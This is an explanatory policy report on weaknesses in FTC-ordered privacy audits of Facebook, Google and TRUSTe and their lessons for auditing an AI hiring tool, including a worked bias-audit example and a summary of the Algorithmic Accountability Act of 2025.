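Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, found that the reports on Google and Facebook were much weaker. Both companies had chosen a type of audit called an attestation, in which management describes its controls and the assessor gives an opinion on that description. This can be circular, because the assessor may certify that a privacy programme is reasonable based on management's assertion that it is. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar certificate to a high jump over a bar the company had designed itself.

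Google's assessment covered seven points, including whether the company had a written privacy programme and staff to work on it. The public version was 22 pages long, although Google's products ranged from email to driverless cars. The assessor said it had "tested" each control, but auditors can count asking an employee whether a control exists as a test. A similar test of the hiring tool would confirm that the developer has a bias-testing policy without submitting any applications to the tool.

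Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, and the hidden passages might describe more rigorous tests. But enough of the criteria were visible to support the main criticism, that the companies had largely set the standards they were assessed against.

The orders also kept most of the results from the public. Facebook sent the FTC its first report in April 2013, according to a letter obtained by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2013). Facebook had to submit later reports only if the agency asked. Outsiders had to request the reports under freedom of information law, and received redacted copies.

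### Facebook's clean reports

PwC's report for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". EPIC (2018) pointed out that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already harvested the personal data of 87 million Facebook users when PwC wrote the report. The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reported that the assessment covered the period in which the consultancy got access to the data.

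According to the Daily Herald, the 54-page document was so heavily redacted that readers couldn't tell exactly what PwC had studied or whether it had seen Facebook's algorithms or source code. PwC said its job did not include checking compliance with privacy laws. Its earlier reports had been just as favourable.

PwC's opinion may have been correct by the criteria it used, which Facebook's management had written. That would be a more serious problem for the system of assessments than a careless auditor, whom the FTC could replace. Ireland's data protection regulator conducted its own examination of Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and, Gray notes, required 45 specific changes. The Irish review applied European law, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but it shows that an examiner with its own criteria could find many things to fix.

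### What changed in 2019

In July 2019 the US government accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) still lets Facebook select its assessor, but a committee of independent directors and an FTC official must approve the choice. Facebook can't remove the assessor unless the committee agrees.

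The new order also changes what the assessor does. The assessor can't base any finding primarily on what management says, and has to identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence behind each finding and explain why it is sufficient. Facebook must disclose all material facts and send every report to the FTC within ten days of completion. The FTC can demand the assessor's documents, and the assessor can't refuse by citing trade secrets. At least once a quarter, the assessor meets the directors' committee without management present.

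The first report under these terms ran to 230 pages and found "substantial" shortfalls, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Facebook called it only "the first step in a long process" in Protti (2021), *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*. The stricter terms probably helped make the report more critical, but Facebook was also building a new programme, which was bound to have more gaps than a mature one. The public copy was still redacted, so outsiders couldn't judge how serious the gaps were.

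Even after the assessments improved, the FTC alleged that Facebook had misrepresented a feature meant to limit apps' access to data after 90 days, and that this had violated both the old order and the new one.

The FTC went further in its order against Herbalife, a multi-level marketing company. According to Gray, the agency must approve the independent auditor's work plan and budget, and it can dismiss the auditor. Similar terms would suit an AI order because they would stop the developer from steering the auditor towards its best product.

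An AI order would also need precise criteria. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC data security order as too vague to enforce, and the agency made later orders more specific, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*. A court could strike down an order to keep the hiring tool "reasonably fair" for the same reason. An order to measure impact ratios by sex and race every six months, for each customer with enough applicants, would be much easier to enforce.

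### When the certifier breaks its promise

An auditor's own advertising has to be truthful too. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors, and it told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013.

TRUSTe said that it missed less than 10% of the checks, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated and said the company regretted falling short of its own standards. The claim of a yearly check was still false for the sites that TRUSTe skipped, and visitors could not tell which ones those were.

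The FTC only had to compare TRUSTe's promise with its records, not show that any certified website had mishandled people's data. TRUSTe paid $200,000, and the FTC (2015) made the order final the following March.

The FTC also objected to wording TRUSTe supplied to its clients. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008, but some clients' privacy policies still used its old model text calling it a non-profit. The order bars TRUSTe from giving other companies the means to make such false statements.

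An AI auditor could face both kinds of claim. If it promised to retest the hiring tool after every update and didn't, its position would be much like TRUSTe's. If it gave the developer a "certified bias-free" badge after a narrow audit, the FTC could argue that it had supplied the means to deceive customers. A case about careless work would be harder to bring, because the FTC would have to show what the auditor had led people to expect. TRUSTe's failure was easy to count, but experts may disagree about whether a bias audit was good enough.

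### Does an audit protect the hiring tool's developer?

Suppose the developer now advertises its tool as "independently audited and bias-free". It did commission a competent outside audit, and had the report before it published the claim. The audit covered version 4.2 of the tool and one client's data, from 6,000 people who applied to the retail chain in one year. The auditor used two fairness measures, both comparing women with men:

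- **Impact ratio.** Of 3,000 women, 1,140 scored 70 or more, as did 1,200 of 3,000 men. The ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.40, or 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.01.
- **Predictive parity, among people the chain hired.** Of 300 women, 240 (80%) passed a three-month probation, as did 246 of 300 men (82%). The gap is 2 percentage points, but the interval runs from 8 points in men's favour to 4 in women's.

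These are good results, but they support only some of what the developer might want to say:

| Wording | Does the audit support it? |
|---|---|
| "In an outside audit of version 4.2, women reached one retailer's cut-off at 95% of the men's rate" | Yes, preferably with the year and the number of applicants |
| "Version 4.2 had an impact ratio above 0.8 for women at one retailer" | Yes, but the developer shouldn't present 0.8 as proof of legal compliance |
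| "Independently audited" | Only with the scope next to it, because buyers may assume that the audit covered race and the version now on sale |
| "Fair to women" | No. The audit used two measures, and buyers may reasonably have others in mind |
| "Works equally well for every ethnic group" | No. The auditor didn't measure race |
| "Bias-free" | No. A finite test can't show that there is no bias at all |

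The two phrases are more misleading together, because a personnel manager would probably conclude that an independent auditor had found the tool free of bias, when no auditor had.

In his statement in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), Ferguson suggested that "bias" might also refer to a developer's intentions, or to its diligence in avoiding artificial disparities during training. The audit doesn't cover either, and an auditor can't learn much about them from applicants' scores.

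The audit gives the developer substantiation for the first two wordings. It could also help against a charge of unfairness, since the FTC's case against Rite Aid relied heavily on the company's failure to test. But it doesn't prevent the FTC from bringing a case. When the agency took action against the identity-protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen argued in dissent that it shouldn't fault a company's data security if an outside assessor had approved it. Gray urges the FTC to state plainly that getting an assessment doesn't make a company safe from enforcement.

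A company can violate an order by submitting an audit narrower than the order requires. In 2017 the government accused Upromise, which was already under an FTC privacy order, of submitting assessments that were "impermissibly narrow in scope". The resulting order required Upromise to get the FTC's approval of both the assessor and the design of the assessment in advance.

An audit can also become evidence against the company that paid for it. The FTC can demand the report, and if the auditor had warned that it hadn't tested for racial bias, the company could hardly claim that advertising its product as "bias-free" was an honest misunderstanding. This risk doesn't justify avoiding audits, but it is a good reason to have the auditor approve the advertisement.

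### The Algorithmic Accountability Act

A bill in Congress would give the FTC a permanent role in checking automated decisions, whether or not a company had broken the law. Senator Ron Wyden and seven colleagues introduced the latest version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, in June 2025. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters.

The bill would apply to companies that use automated systems for such decisions and have average yearly receipts above $50 million, equity above $250 million, or identifying information on more than a million people that they use for these systems. The thresholds for a developer that supplies those companies would be lower, at $5 million in receipts or $25 million in equity. The retail chain would very likely have to comply, and the hiring tool's developer might too.

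Both would have to assess the tool's effects before and after putting it into use, including any difference in performance by race, sex, age or disability. They would also have to compare test results with results in practice, try to reduce serious harms, and send the FTC a summary before launch and every year afterwards.

The bill wouldn't require an independent audit. Companies would carry out their own impact assessments and consult outsiders "to the extent possible", which could include independent auditors. The full assessments could stay private. The FTC would run a public database listing each company, the kind of decision and the types of measure the company used, but the bill doesn't require the database to include the results. An applicant might learn that the retail chain had calculated impact ratios, but not what the ratios were.

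EPIC (2025), which has supported the bill since its first version in 2019, argues that the bill would bring transparency and accountability to decisions that greatly affect people's lives. The bill would also fix some problems with New York City's law. Companies would report to the regulator before using a tool, developers would also have duties, and the FTC would get a technology bureau with at least 50 staff. A violation would count as breaking an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties without first obtaining an order. State attorneys general could also sue.

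An obvious objection is that compliance would be expensive, since a large employer might have to document dozens of systems. The bill would require the FTC to consider the administrative burden on companies and on the agency. Companies could also report that a requirement was infeasible, for example because they had no data on applicants' race. Such reports would sometimes be true, but accepting them would give companies a reason not to collect the data. And because companies would do the assessments themselves, the FTC could receive thousands of reassuring summaries and have the staff to check only a few.

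The bill would give the FTC two years to write the rules, which would apply two years after that. If it became law in early 2027, it might not bind anyone until 2031.

LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Senate bill as pending in the commerce committee. The House version, which Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in September 2025, is also in committee and has 31 sponsors, all Democrats, according to LegiScan. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.
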